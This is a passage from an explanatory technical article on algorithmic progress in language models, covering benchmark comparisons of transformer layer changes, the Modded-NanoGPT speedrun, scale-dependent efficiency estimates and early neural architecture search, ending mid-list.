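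Scores on individual benchmarks are noisier than their average. When the researchers retrained the baseline on a different brand of chip, the average moved by 0.01 points, but the score on one test of yes-or-no questions moved by 2.9.

The study divided each change's gain by 0.21 to get a z-score and flagged any score beyond 2 in either direction. A useless change has about a 5 percent chance of being flagged by luck. With 19 useless changes, the chance that at least one would be flagged is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 percent. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying each p-value (the probability of so large a difference from noise alone) by the number of tests. HybridNorm, which changes where the layer normalizes, has a z-score of 3.19 and a p-value of 0.0014. Multiplied by 19, this becomes 0.027, which is below the usual limit of 0.05. QK-Norm has a z-score of 2.51 and a p-value of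 0.012, which becomes 0.23, well above the limit. A change needs a gain of about 0.6 points to stay below the limit after the correction.

| Change | What it does | Points at 1.2B | Corrected p | Points at 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick (Tencent version) | Zeroes below-average attention shares | +0.93 | 0.00015 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Normalizes after the feed-forward addition | +0.67 | 0.027 | Training failed |
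| QK-Norm | Normalizes queries and keys | +0.53 | 0.23 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes before and after each part | +0.51 | 0.27 | +0.99 |
| Squared ReLU | Replaces SwiGLU | +0.49 | 0.35 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Subtracts some heads' scores from others' | +0.45 | 0.61 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Combines two changes | +0.34 | 1 | +1.69 |
| Gated attention + QK-Norm | Combines two changes | +0.26 | 1 | Not tested |
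| Softmax cap | Limits scores to ±50 | +0.25 | 1 | Not tested |
| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | Combines two changes | +0.23 | 1 | +1.18 |
| Value residual | Mixes first-layer values into later layers | +0.17 | 1 | Not tested |
| GeGLU | Replaces SwiGLU | +0.05 | 1 | Not tested |
| DenseFormer | Averages earlier layers with fixed weights | −0.20 | 1 | Not tested |
| Differential attention | Subtracts one softmax from another | −0.50 | 0.27 | Not tested |
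| LayerScale | Starts each part's output near zero | −0.91 | 0.00018 | Not tested |
| Hyper-connections | Adds a second, slower residual stream | −2.03 | Below 0.0001 | Training failed |
| Attention residuals | Weights earlier layers by relevance | −6.11 | Below 0.0001 | −6.67 |
| Scalable softmax | Scales scores with text length | −6.21 | Below 0.0001 | Training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | Scores each token independently | −16.12 | Below 0.0001 | −18.03 |

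Six changes nominally improved the model, six made it worse, and seven had effects within the noise. After the correction, only Softpick and HybridNorm still count as improvements, while five of the six changes that made the model worse still count as harmful.

The correction probably rejects some real gains. If all 19 changes were useless, chance alone should produce about 0.5 nominal improvements on average, but there were six. A less strict method, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5 percent, also keeps QK-Norm, Sandwich Norm and squared ReLU.

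However, the p-values assume that the noise estimate is exact, when it comes from only three runs. A t-test that allows for this gives a p-value of about 0.06 for Softpick's main run and about 0.11 for HybridNorm's, before any correction for multiple tests. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick with three seeds, and all three runs scored higher than the best baseline run. Their test on those six runs gives p = 0.005, or 0.10 after multiplying by 19 to correct for multiple tests. Softpick's gain is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than a corrected p-value of 0.00015 suggests.

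The winning function also differs from the published Softpick. Zhao and colleagues computed max(0, softmax(x) − 1/n) for n tokens, which subtracts 1/n from each token's share and sets any negative result to zero. In the example with scores of 2, 0 and −1, their version gives the first token a share of 0.51, while the published formula gives it 0.91. Their result is therefore evidence for a new function with the same name, not for the published Softpick, which did worse than softmax at 1.8 billion parameters.

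### What the gains are worth in compute

The best changes in this comparison barely lowered the loss. Softpick reduced it from 2.489 to 2.481, and QK-Norm reduced it to 2.477. On the curve by Kaplan and colleagues, these gains are equivalent to using about 1.06 and 1.10 times the compute. Both gains are smaller than the 0.015 difference in the baseline's loss between the two brands of chip.

The benchmark average gives a higher estimate. The unmodified 3-billion-parameter model scored 49.9 percent, 1.6 points above the smaller baseline, after training on the same amount of text with about 2.5 times the compute. At that rate, Softpick's gain of 0.93 points matches the gain from using about 1.7 times the compute. This estimate depends on a single large baseline run, so it could easily be far off. Even so, 1.7 is far below the factor of 10 that would equal a year of progress by Epoch AI's central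 estimate.

### A small loss penalty and near-random answers

Sigmoid attention's loss was only 2.4 percent above the baseline's, but its benchmark average was 32 percent, roughly what random guessing would score on these tests.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model could no longer focus on one particular token. They report that its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 42 percent to nearly zero, while the other eleven benchmarks fell by 3 to 8 points each. However, these losses would lower the average by at most 11 points, so they cannot explain a 16-point fall.

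Text length is another possible cause. The formula for sigmoid attention in this comparison divides each share by the length of the text. The training texts and the held-out texts used to measure loss were all 1,024 tokens long, but most benchmark questions are much shorter. If the code divides by the actual length of each question, attention outputs would be far larger during the benchmarks than in training. Scalable softmax also has a factor that depends on length, and it shows a similar pattern: its loss is 3 percent higher and its benchmark score is 6 points lower. Zhao and colleagues report no test that distinguishes this explanation from theirs. Under either explanation, loss alone is not a reliable way to judge changes to attention.

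### From 1.2 to 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then trained the baseline and 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Three of the 12 failed during training, including HybridNorm. HybridNorm normalizes before attention, as current models do, but its feed-forward part F uses the original transformer's order, Norm(x + F(x)) instead of x + F(Norm(x)). Earlier research had found that this order can make deep models unstable, and the large model had 28 layers instead of 24. All three HybridNorm runs, each with a different seed, collapsed between steps 2,800 and 3,500, shortly after the learning rate peaked, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Different settings might have prevented the failure, but the researchers did not try any.

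The seven other promising changes all finished training and beat the baseline by 0.93 to 1.69 points. Their average gain was 1.2 points, up from 0.5 at 1.2 billion parameters. These results are the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of the comparison, because two of the seven had been within the noise at the smaller size and would have looked worthless in a single small test.

The seven gains are not independent, however, because all of them are measured against the same baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, all seven changes look better than they are. To explain the whole average gain, its score would have to be 1.2 points too low, nearly six times the seed noise at the smaller size. That seems unlikely, but nobody has measured the noise at 3 billion parameters. An unlucky baseline would also have made the two failed changes that finished training look better, but both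 fell slightly further behind the baseline.

The ranking changed a great deal between the two sizes. QK-Norm with GeGLU rose from seventh place to first, and Softpick fell from first to sixth. With only seven changes and mostly single runs, this could also be noise. But it suggests that screening designs on small models may separate good changes from bad ones without identifying the best.

### What a fixed recipe can miss

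Keeping every setting fixed prevents researchers from mistaking better settings for a better layer. But the fixed settings here suit the baseline, and some changes are useful because they make other settings possible.

Qiu and colleagues tested gated attention in 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. At a learning rate of 0.008, training failed without the gate and succeeded with it. Zhao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003, so their comparison could not show this benefit.

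The training runs were also short. For the model with 1.2 billion parameters, 23 billion tokens is about 19 per parameter, close to the Chinchilla rule of thumb. For the model with 3 billion, it is fewer than eight, far below what developers use in practice. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that LayerScale, which starts with the output of each part close to zero, may have needed more time to catch up.

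Like Softpick, some of the other changes differ from their published versions. The researchers simplified hyper-connections because their code could not support the full design. They also applied Selective Attention within each layer, while the original accumulates its effect across layers. A poor result for a simplified version is weak evidence about the original. The researchers also ran most changes only once, so a gain or loss of a few tenths of a point is little evidence that any one change helps or hurts.

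### Gated attention in larger models

Qiu and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested gated attention at a larger scale and report clearer gains. They used a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for each token, and trained it on 400 billion tokens, about 17 times as many as Zhao and colleagues used. Gated attention lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. This is a 2.5 percent reduction in loss, about the same as training with 1.7 times the compute would give. Scores rose from 58.8 to 60.8 percent on a broad knowledge test and from 52.9 to 55.3 percent on grade-school mathematics problems.

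The gate adds about 200 million weights, so the gain might have come from the extra size. To test this, the researchers trained ungated models with more heads or more experts. The best of these reached a perplexity of 5.95, even though one had 400 million extra weights. A model with a smaller gate, which uses one number per head and adds only 1.6 million weights, reached 5.79. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from the gate itself.

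The gain was smaller in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward network in these models to keep the total size the same after adding the gate. In a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.18 to 6.13, about the same gain as using 1.1 times the compute. The version that Zhao and colleagues used, with one number per head, lowered perplexity in a 48-layer model only from 7.42 to 7.37. An effect this small would be hard to detect with the benchmarks Zhao and colleagues used, so the two sets of results are compatible. Qiu and colleagues report one figure per model and don't report how much results vary between random seeds, so their smallest gains are uncertain.

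The gate made its largest difference on long texts. The researchers trained their models to handle 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 128,000 with a technique that rescales how a model represents positions in the text. On a test of long-text skills at 128,000 tokens, the standard model scored 31.7 and the gated model 58.8. At 32,000 tokens, the extension lowered the standard model's score from 79.5 to 37.9, but the gated model's only from 79.8 to 72.9. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the standard model depends on its attention sinks, and that these adapt poorly when the positions change. A gain of 27 points or more from one small change is the closest thing to a jump in any of these experiments. It appeared only after the extension, so it would not have been visible in the pretraining loss or in earlier benchmark scores.

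### Attention residuals, from failure to adoption

The results for attention residuals conflict more sharply. In a standard transformer, the input to each layer is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, each with a weight of one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replace this sum with a weighted average. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula, which in simplified notation is

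aₗ = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ, where the weights αᵢ are the softmax of qₗ · RMSNorm(vᵢ)

Here v₀ is the token's initial vector, vᵢ is the output of layer i, and qₗ is a query that layer l learns during training. Layer l can draw heavily on one earlier layer and ignore another, and the weights differ from token to token. The full version keeps every earlier output in memory, so a block version reduces this load by adding up the outputs within groups of layers and choosing among the groups.

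In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the full version raised the loss by 13 percent and lowered benchmark scores by 6 points. The researchers report that they checked their code line by line against the original paper, but their printed formula divides each score by √d, about 45 in their model, and the formula in *Depth Memory* does not. Dividing by 45 keeps the weights close to equal unless the query becomes very large, so their layers may have had trouble favoring any earlier layer. They also started the queries at small random values, whereas *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes queries that start at zero. This difference matters less because the weights begin almost equal in both cases.

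The developers' own evidence comes from larger models. Sebastian Raschka's explanatory article *Attention Residuals* describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested the block version. Moonshot's released Kimi Linear model, which has 48 billion parameters, uses the ordinary sum. The company trained two models for a separate experiment, with the layers grouped into about eight blocks. According to a summary of the research, also titled *Attention Residuals*, the advantage was equivalent to training with 1.25 times the compute.

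At least one other large model uses the method. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses the block version and adds a learned scale, which improved results in its developers' experiments. This suggests that the method works outside Moonshot, but does not show how much it adds. If the figure of 1.25 is right, attention residuals are worth about five weeks of progress at a pace of tenfold a year, or about four months at twofold.

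## Whether small changes add up, and which ones grow with scale

If their effects multiplied, twenty changes with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.03 each would together give a gain of 1.03²⁰ = 1.81. That is slightly more than the best single changes to a layer achieved in controlled comparisons. A gain of 10, which is Epoch AI's central guess for a year of progress, would take 78 such changes. A laboratory that put all 78 into its next model would produce a sudden gain even though each change was small.

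The effects of such changes overlap when they fix the same weakness or save time on the same part of the model. QK-Norm and a cap on attention scores both stop the scores from growing too large, so a model that has one gains little from the other. Similarly, if attention takes 40 percent of training time, a change that halves that time saves 20 percent of the original total, and a second change that halves it again saves only 10 percent. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, QK-Norm alone added 0.53 points and Selective Attention alone added 0.45, but using both added only 0.23, though differences this small could be noise.

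Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured overlap more clearly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a 2017-style transformer and modernized its activation function, normalization, encoding of word order and learning-rate schedule. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary on the paper, the separate gains multiply to a factor of 3.5, but the changes together gave only 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, that is about a fifth of the expected gain. With the same overlap, twenty gains of 3 percent would combine to a factor of 1.13 instead of 1.81.

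### From 45 minutes to 77 seconds

The *Modded-NanoGPT* speedrun (Jordan, 2024) is a public contest with a detailed log of small improvements. Contestants try to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed body of web text as fast as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. They may change almost anything except the text, but they must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1 percent, that the average loss meets the target. Each new record builds on the last one, so its speedup is what the change adds to all the earlier changes, excluding any gain they already provided.

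Karpathy's code set the starting point in May 2024 by training a copy of GPT-2, a model from 2019, in 45 minutes. By January 2025 the record was just under three minutes, and it stayed there until July. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes its fall to 2 minutes 20 seconds within the next three months. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the time was 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speedup, or about 4.6 percent per record on average.

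Recent gains are smaller. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a record of 81.2 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the previous one. The contestants cut 30 training steps by adding an attention gate with one learned number per head, which they found after dozens of failed experiments. In June, Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds on social media, 35 times faster than at the start. Contestants thus made training 15 times faster in the first eight months and another 2.3 times faster in the next sixteen.

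The log gives a short description of each record up to January 2025. The table groups the 20 improvements by those descriptions. Shares are on a logarithmic scale.

| Main content of the record | Records | Combined speedup | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 6 | 2.5× | 34% |
| Optimizer and training settings | 3 | 1.4× | 13% |
| Systems work | 3 | 1.3× | 10% |
| Several of these at once | 8 | 3.2× | 42% |

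The largest architecture record introduced squared ReLU, QK-Norm and two smaller changes, and cut the time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes. The main optimizer record introduced Muon and cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. For each weight matrix, an optimizer calculates a matrix of adjustments, G, which can be written as USVᵀ, where S holds the strength of the adjustment in each direction. Muon uses roughly UVᵀ instead, so that no direction dominates. The systems records made the same calculations run faster, for example by upgrading the software library or storing numbers with less precision.

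The exact shares can't be determined from the log because so many records mix several kinds of change. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a post from the team behind the Gundlach study, used an AI model to put each record into a single category and also found that architecture contributed most. The post estimates that almost all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations, and only a factor of 1.1 from running them faster. The log fits this estimate. By January 2025, the number of tokens needed for training had fallen by a factor of 13.7, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, and training time had fallen by a factor of 15, so each token took almost as long to process as at the start. The systems records probably offset time added by other changes, such as Muon's extra calculations.

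So small changes can add up to a large gain. Anyone who switched from the original code to the January 2025 version would have gained a factor of 15 at once. But the original code was easy to improve because it copied a 2019 design. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to techniques they adapted, and only 1.6 to ideas they invented. A leading developer already uses most of what the contestants imported, so it could not expect a similar jump from combining known improvements.

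Some of the gains also shrink in larger models. When Jordan scaled the October 2024 code up to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the larger GPT-2 on a common-sense test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code. That is about 2.5 times cheaper, whereas the same code was at least 3.4 times faster on the small model, though the comparison is rough because the two measures differ. Jordan agrees that some tricks are unlikely to work at scale. Muon is an exception, since the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. But in its post, Gundlach's team finds no contest change whose gain clearly grows with scale.

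### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

Estimates of progress for the field as a whole are much higher. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to the published results of many language models and concluded that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. From 2012 to 2023, this reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions produced that reduction.

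Gundlach and colleagues started with small models and used the LSTM (long short-term memory network) as their reference point. The LSTM, which keeps what it has read in a memory of fixed size, was the main type of recurrent network that the transformer replaced. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold reduction in the compute needed to reach the loss that a transformer reaches with 10¹⁵ FLOP.

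The researchers used estimates from other papers for changes they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better training text and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. These multiply to 9.6, and 7.9 × 9.6 is about 76. A factor of 290 remained unexplained.

The researchers then tested whether the gains depend on the amount of compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers at many sizes, none above 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The results fit these curves, where C is training compute in FLOP:

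LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

2017-style transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 · C^(−0.089)

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its lead widens. The modern transformer has a scaling exponent of 0.093, close to the older one's 0.089. Six years of refinements therefore made transformers somewhat more efficient but hardly changed how quickly their loss falls with compute.

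Forethought reports that in the paper's first version, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the gain grows as a power of compute, the exponent is log₁₀(28/6)/2, or about 0.33. The fitted curves give the same value (0.089/0.067 − 1 = 0.33). Vaswani and colleagues put the training compute of their smaller transformer at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 33 times the compute of the second point. At that compute, the power law gives a gain of 28 × 33^0.33, or about 89, close to the paper's extrapolation of 91 for the compute of 2017.

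At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute the researchers assign to 2023, the two curves differ by a factor of about 1,400. The paper breaks almost the same gain into two factors that multiply together. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, assuming developers followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues and built models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Correcting that mistake, as Hoffmann and colleagues did in 2022, contributes a further factor of 3.7.

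The correction's value also depends on scale, although the correction doesn't alter any layer. By the paper's formula, that value rises from 3.7 to about 7 at 10²³ FLOP and to more than 40 at 10²⁵. The mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, which helps explain why nobody noticed it for two years.

The total depends on the version of the paper. In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues account for a factor of 6,930 and attribute close to 90 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to scale-dependent changes. A revision that cites work from September 2026 lowers the total to about 3,360, the product of 352 and 3.7 for scale-dependent changes and 2.6 for everything else. The scale-dependent share is almost unchanged at 88 percent, but a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

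These totals are much less certain than the small-scale measurements. Epoch AI notes that the researchers trained LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extended the curves across five orders of magnitude. To test the effect of this extrapolation, Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent while holding the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Throughout that range, the transformer and the corrected balance of model size and text still accounted for most of the gain.

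The small models also predict very poorly. The researchers measured the factor of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, where the model gives the correct token a probability of about 0.5 percent. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers followed an earlier recipe and let its training signal reach back only 32 tokens, while the transformer could attend to as many as 128. They acknowledge that better settings might improve how LSTMs scale.

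### How one invention can look like many

Suppose a developer switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, never changes the algorithm again, and quadruples its compute every year. The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with compute C as C^0.33, so it rises by a factor of 4^0.33, or 1.58, every year. An analyst who compares each new model with an LSTM will record 58 percent algorithmic progress a year, although the algorithm has not changed since 2018.

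The analyst's figures are correct, because each new model beats an LSTM by a wider margin than the last. But the developer could not have made those gains without the extra compute. Gundlach and colleagues do a similar calculation for a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers, because the researchers assume a constant twofold gain over those.

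Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses a similar example to argue that the eight-month halving time mostly reflects the method used to estimate it. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and amount of training text, add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year. This is a rough guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models.

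Progress looks far slower at fixed compute. According to Forethought, the first version of the Gundlach paper gives a total gain of 21,400 times when compute grows as it did historically, but only 155 times when compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The post from Gundlach's team converts the 155-fold gain into an annual gain of 1.58 times between 2012 and 2023. It reports a similar annual gain of 1.61 times for the speedrun, spread over the seven years since GPT-2.

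The agreement is probably a coincidence. Most of the 155 comes from the switch to the transformer, which the speedrun already used at its start. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the experiments imply a factor of 2.85 and the speedrun implies 6.77.

The transformer probably caused a sudden jump. Ho and colleagues estimate that it improved on earlier designs by a factor of 7.2 (95 percent interval 3.3 to 45.7), which they equate to nearly two years of progress. Even the low end of the interval is worth 14 months at the rate of progress they estimate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain larger than 7.2 at 2017 levels of compute. The transformer's advantage then kept growing, which added to measured progress, so it caused both a jump and a change in the rate of progress. But the transformer was a whole new architecture, not a small change to a layer.

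### Better data, faster hardware and insiders' estimates

The Epoch AI essay, whose author worked on some of the earlier estimates, says that scale-dependent changes matter but probably don't explain everything. Published estimates of progress range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, partly because developers rarely disclose enough about their models. Many estimates also assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The essay cites a critic who argues that, without this assumption, the rate could be up to nine times slower than one of the author's own estimates.

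Epoch AI's main alternative explanation is better training data. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds a gain that large hard to attribute to algorithms, because the two designs are not that different. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and text written by other models. Training a small model to imitate a larger one can take especially little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the compute. Epoch AI adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms cannot easily explain.

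The contribution of data is hard to isolate. Karpathy matched the small GPT-2 on a common-sense test with about a tenth as many training tokens, using filtered educational web pages. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, while Karpathy used each page once. Gundlach's team concludes in its post that the better text alone accounted for a factor of 2 to 4, and that much of the rest came from avoiding repetition and choosing a better amount of text. The filtered pages may also suit that test unusually well.

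Karpathy also reports a larger total gain. He calculated that matching GPT-2's largest version cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold drop (quoted in Willison, 2026). Byrnes suggests that this could break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the hardware and 8 from better data. These numbers show that a 600-fold drop is compatible with modest progress in architecture, but they do not confirm his account, because he chose them to show that it could fit the total.

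Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes something closer to a steady accumulation of small changes. In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes, he writes that every leading company regularly finds improvements, often worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. He guesses that together they amount to a factor of about 4 a year. Eight gains of 1.2 would be enough to reach that if their effects multiplied fully.

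Byrnes replies that such a pace implies a factor of at least 3,000 over seven years, and he suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60 to 40 percent, and its engineers then bring it back to 60. The engineers might record a gain of 1.5, although the company is only getting the normal output from the chips it bought. Such gains are also limited, because no company can use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Amodei knows unpublished results, but no public experiments show layer changes producing gains close to a factor of 4 a year.

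Forethought thinks the case for scale dependence may be stronger than Gundlach and colleagues claim, because they treat the gain from mixture-of-experts models as constant. It also suspects that the kind of reinforcement learning used for reasoning models works much better in large models, though nobody has measured this cleanly. Some gains shrink with scale instead. Forethought cites one paper reporting that filtering the training text helps at low compute but hurts at high compute.

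Forethought's argument implies that capping the size of training runs would also slow algorithmic progress, because many improvements are useful only in larger runs. However, Forethought warns against extrapolating from the past, because future levels of compute may make new inventions worthwhile that nobody can recognize as useful today.

### Changes that mainly cut cost

Many recent changes to attention aim to reduce the memory or computation a model needs to run while keeping about the same quality. When a model writes text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory to avoid recalculating them. At two bytes per number, a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, divided into 32 heads of 128 numbers each, stores 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes for every token, or about half a megabyte. A text of 128,000 tokens takes up 67 gigabytes, most of the memory of an H100 chip.

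Designers have several ways to reduce this. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. Latent attention stores one short vector per token in each layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it with weight matrices. Sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the others, for example the most recent few thousand. Linear attention drops softmax and merges all earlier tokens into one matrix per head:

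Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, with output qₜᵀSₜ

Here qₜ, kₜ and vₜ are the query, key and value of token t. S stays the same size however long the text is. The table gives the memory each design would need in the example model, calculated from these definitions.

| Attention design | What each layer stores | Memory at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32 keys and 32 values per token | 67 GB |
| Grouped-query | 8 keys and 8 values per token | 17 GB |
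| Latent | One vector of 576 numbers per token | 4.7 GB |
| Sparse, recent tokens only | Keys and values of the last 4,096 tokens | 2.1 GB |
| Linear | One 128 × 128 matrix per head | 0.03 GB |

These savings can reduce quality. Byrnes recounts that the first version of sharing, in which all heads used a single set of keys and values, made long texts practical but performed worse than standard attention. Grouped-query and latent attention later recovered most of the lost quality. Linear attention, like the LSTM, has a memory of fixed size, which cannot keep every detail of a long text. One compromise is to use linear attention in three quarters of the layers and standard attention in the rest, which would bring the example model down to about 17 gigabytes.

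The computation saved by reducing attention comparisons depends on the length of the text. For a text of n tokens and a model of width d, comparing tokens takes on average n/(12d) times as many operations as applying the layer's weight matrices. In the example model, that ratio is 2 percent at 1,024 tokens and 260 percent at 128,000. Eliminating the comparisons entirely would therefore speed up the model by only 2 percent on the short texts, but by a factor of 3.6 on the longest ones. In the speedrun, the record fell from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes when a contestant used a new software library to replace full attention within short texts with limited attention windows within much longer ones. That improvement combines the effects of the new attention pattern and faster code.

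These savings make a model more capable only when its developer uses them for something, such as longer texts, more training or longer chains of reasoning. A developer that previously found long texts impractical might see a sudden gain on tasks that need them. Estimates of training efficiency hardly reflect these savings because they leave out the cost of running the model.

Mixture-of-experts models save computation in the feed-forward network instead. Each layer has many separate networks, E₁, E₂ and so on, and a small router scores them for each token x. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its score gᵢ:

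y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Qiu and colleagues used a model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for each token. It needs about a sixth as much computation as a model that uses all 15 billion, but just as much memory for its weights.

Estimates of how much training compute mixture-of-experts models save are in dispute. Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 2 at every scale. Forethought cites two scaling studies with much larger gains, a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, and in both the gain grows with compute. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, since the larger one appears at a hundredth of the compute. A reader's comment on MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a summary by the laboratory behind the Gundlach paper, suggests one reason other comparisons find smaller gains. The best amount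 of text per active parameter differs between mixture-of-experts and dense models, so an experiment that does not choose it separately for each will understate what mixture-of-experts models can save.

At a tenfold rate of progress per year, a sevenfold gain is worth about ten months of progress and a twentyfold gain about sixteen. If the higher figure is right, the mixture of experts is the only change inside the transformer that would be worth more than a year. But developers introduced it over several years and in successively larger models, so users would have experienced its gains as faster progress rather than a sudden jump.

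## How automated search works and what it found before language-model agents

People found nearly all the changes described so far by hand. One exception is squared ReLU, which a program at Google found in 2021 by training about 25,000 small models. The program altered a working design at random and kept the alterations that scored well. It could not read papers or reason about designs, so its results are a fair measure of what trial and error can find without a language model.

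### The three parts of a search

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, split a search into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program can try. The search method is the rule for choosing the next design, and the evaluation method is the rule for scoring it.

Search spaces grow quickly with the number of design decisions. Ten decisions with four options each already allow about a million designs, so a program can test only a tiny sample of a realistic space. Researchers usually shrink the space by searching for one small block and stacking copies of it.

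The simplest search method picks designs at random. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) also covers methods that learn from earlier scores. Evolutionary methods alter designs that have scored well, reinforcement learning trains a second network to propose designs, and gradient-based methods blend all the options and gradually adjust the blend.

Training a design in full gives the most accurate score but takes the most compute. A program can save compute by stopping weak candidates early or by making all candidates share one set of weights. Li and Talwalkar estimate that these methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but the resulting scores are less reliable.

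### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a small recurrent network, the controller, to write out each design as a series of choices. For an image-recognition network, the choices include the size and number of filters in each layer. The program then trains the proposed network and uses its accuracy on held-out images to calculate a reward, R. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller's weights θ in the direction

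(R − b) · ∇ log P(design | θ)

where P is the probability that the controller gave to this design and b is a moving average of earlier rewards. Designs with above-average rewards become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

The image search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, one per graphics chip. The best one misclassified 3.65 percent of test images, compared with 3.74 percent for a similar human design, though another version of the human design did better, at 3.46 percent.

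For language, Zoph and Le searched for a recurrent cell, the formula that combines a recurrent network's memory with the next word. The program tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text, the best model lowered the record perplexity from 66.0 to 62.4. However, it had more than twice as many parameters as the previous record holder, and a version similar in size to that model reached only 64.0. In Li and Talwalkar's comparison, an ordinary LSTM of that size reached 57.3 when trained with a better method of preventing memorization. Improving the old cell's training therefore helped more than replacing the cell.

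The search space also excluded the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced the following year, because every candidate processed text one position after another.

### Starting from the transformer

In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), So, Liang and Le gave evolution a better starting point by filling the first population with copies of the transformer. The paper reports a record score on English-to-German translation. A smaller version of the new design matched the larger of the two original transformers with 37.6 percent fewer parameters.

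*Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the search at up to $150,000, on 200 of Google's TPU chips, compared with about $1,250 for a gradient-based search that produced slightly better results in three of four runs.

The evaluation method was also flawed because it compared designs after an equal number of training steps and ignored how long each step took. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) compared designs at equal compute and found that the Evolved Transformer's advantage shrank or disappeared. At 110 million parameters, the Evolved Transformer needed about 12 percent more compute than the original transformer to reach the same quality after a standard training run, because it has more layers at the same size and runs more slowly.

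### One round of evolution

The Primer search fixed this flaw by giving every design the same amount of training time, so a slow design had to learn more from each step. It represents a transformer layer as a list of 37 basic instructions, such as "add", "multiply" and "take the maximum". Each round has four steps:

1. The program draws ten designs at random from a population of 100 and picks the one with the lowest perplexity as the parent.
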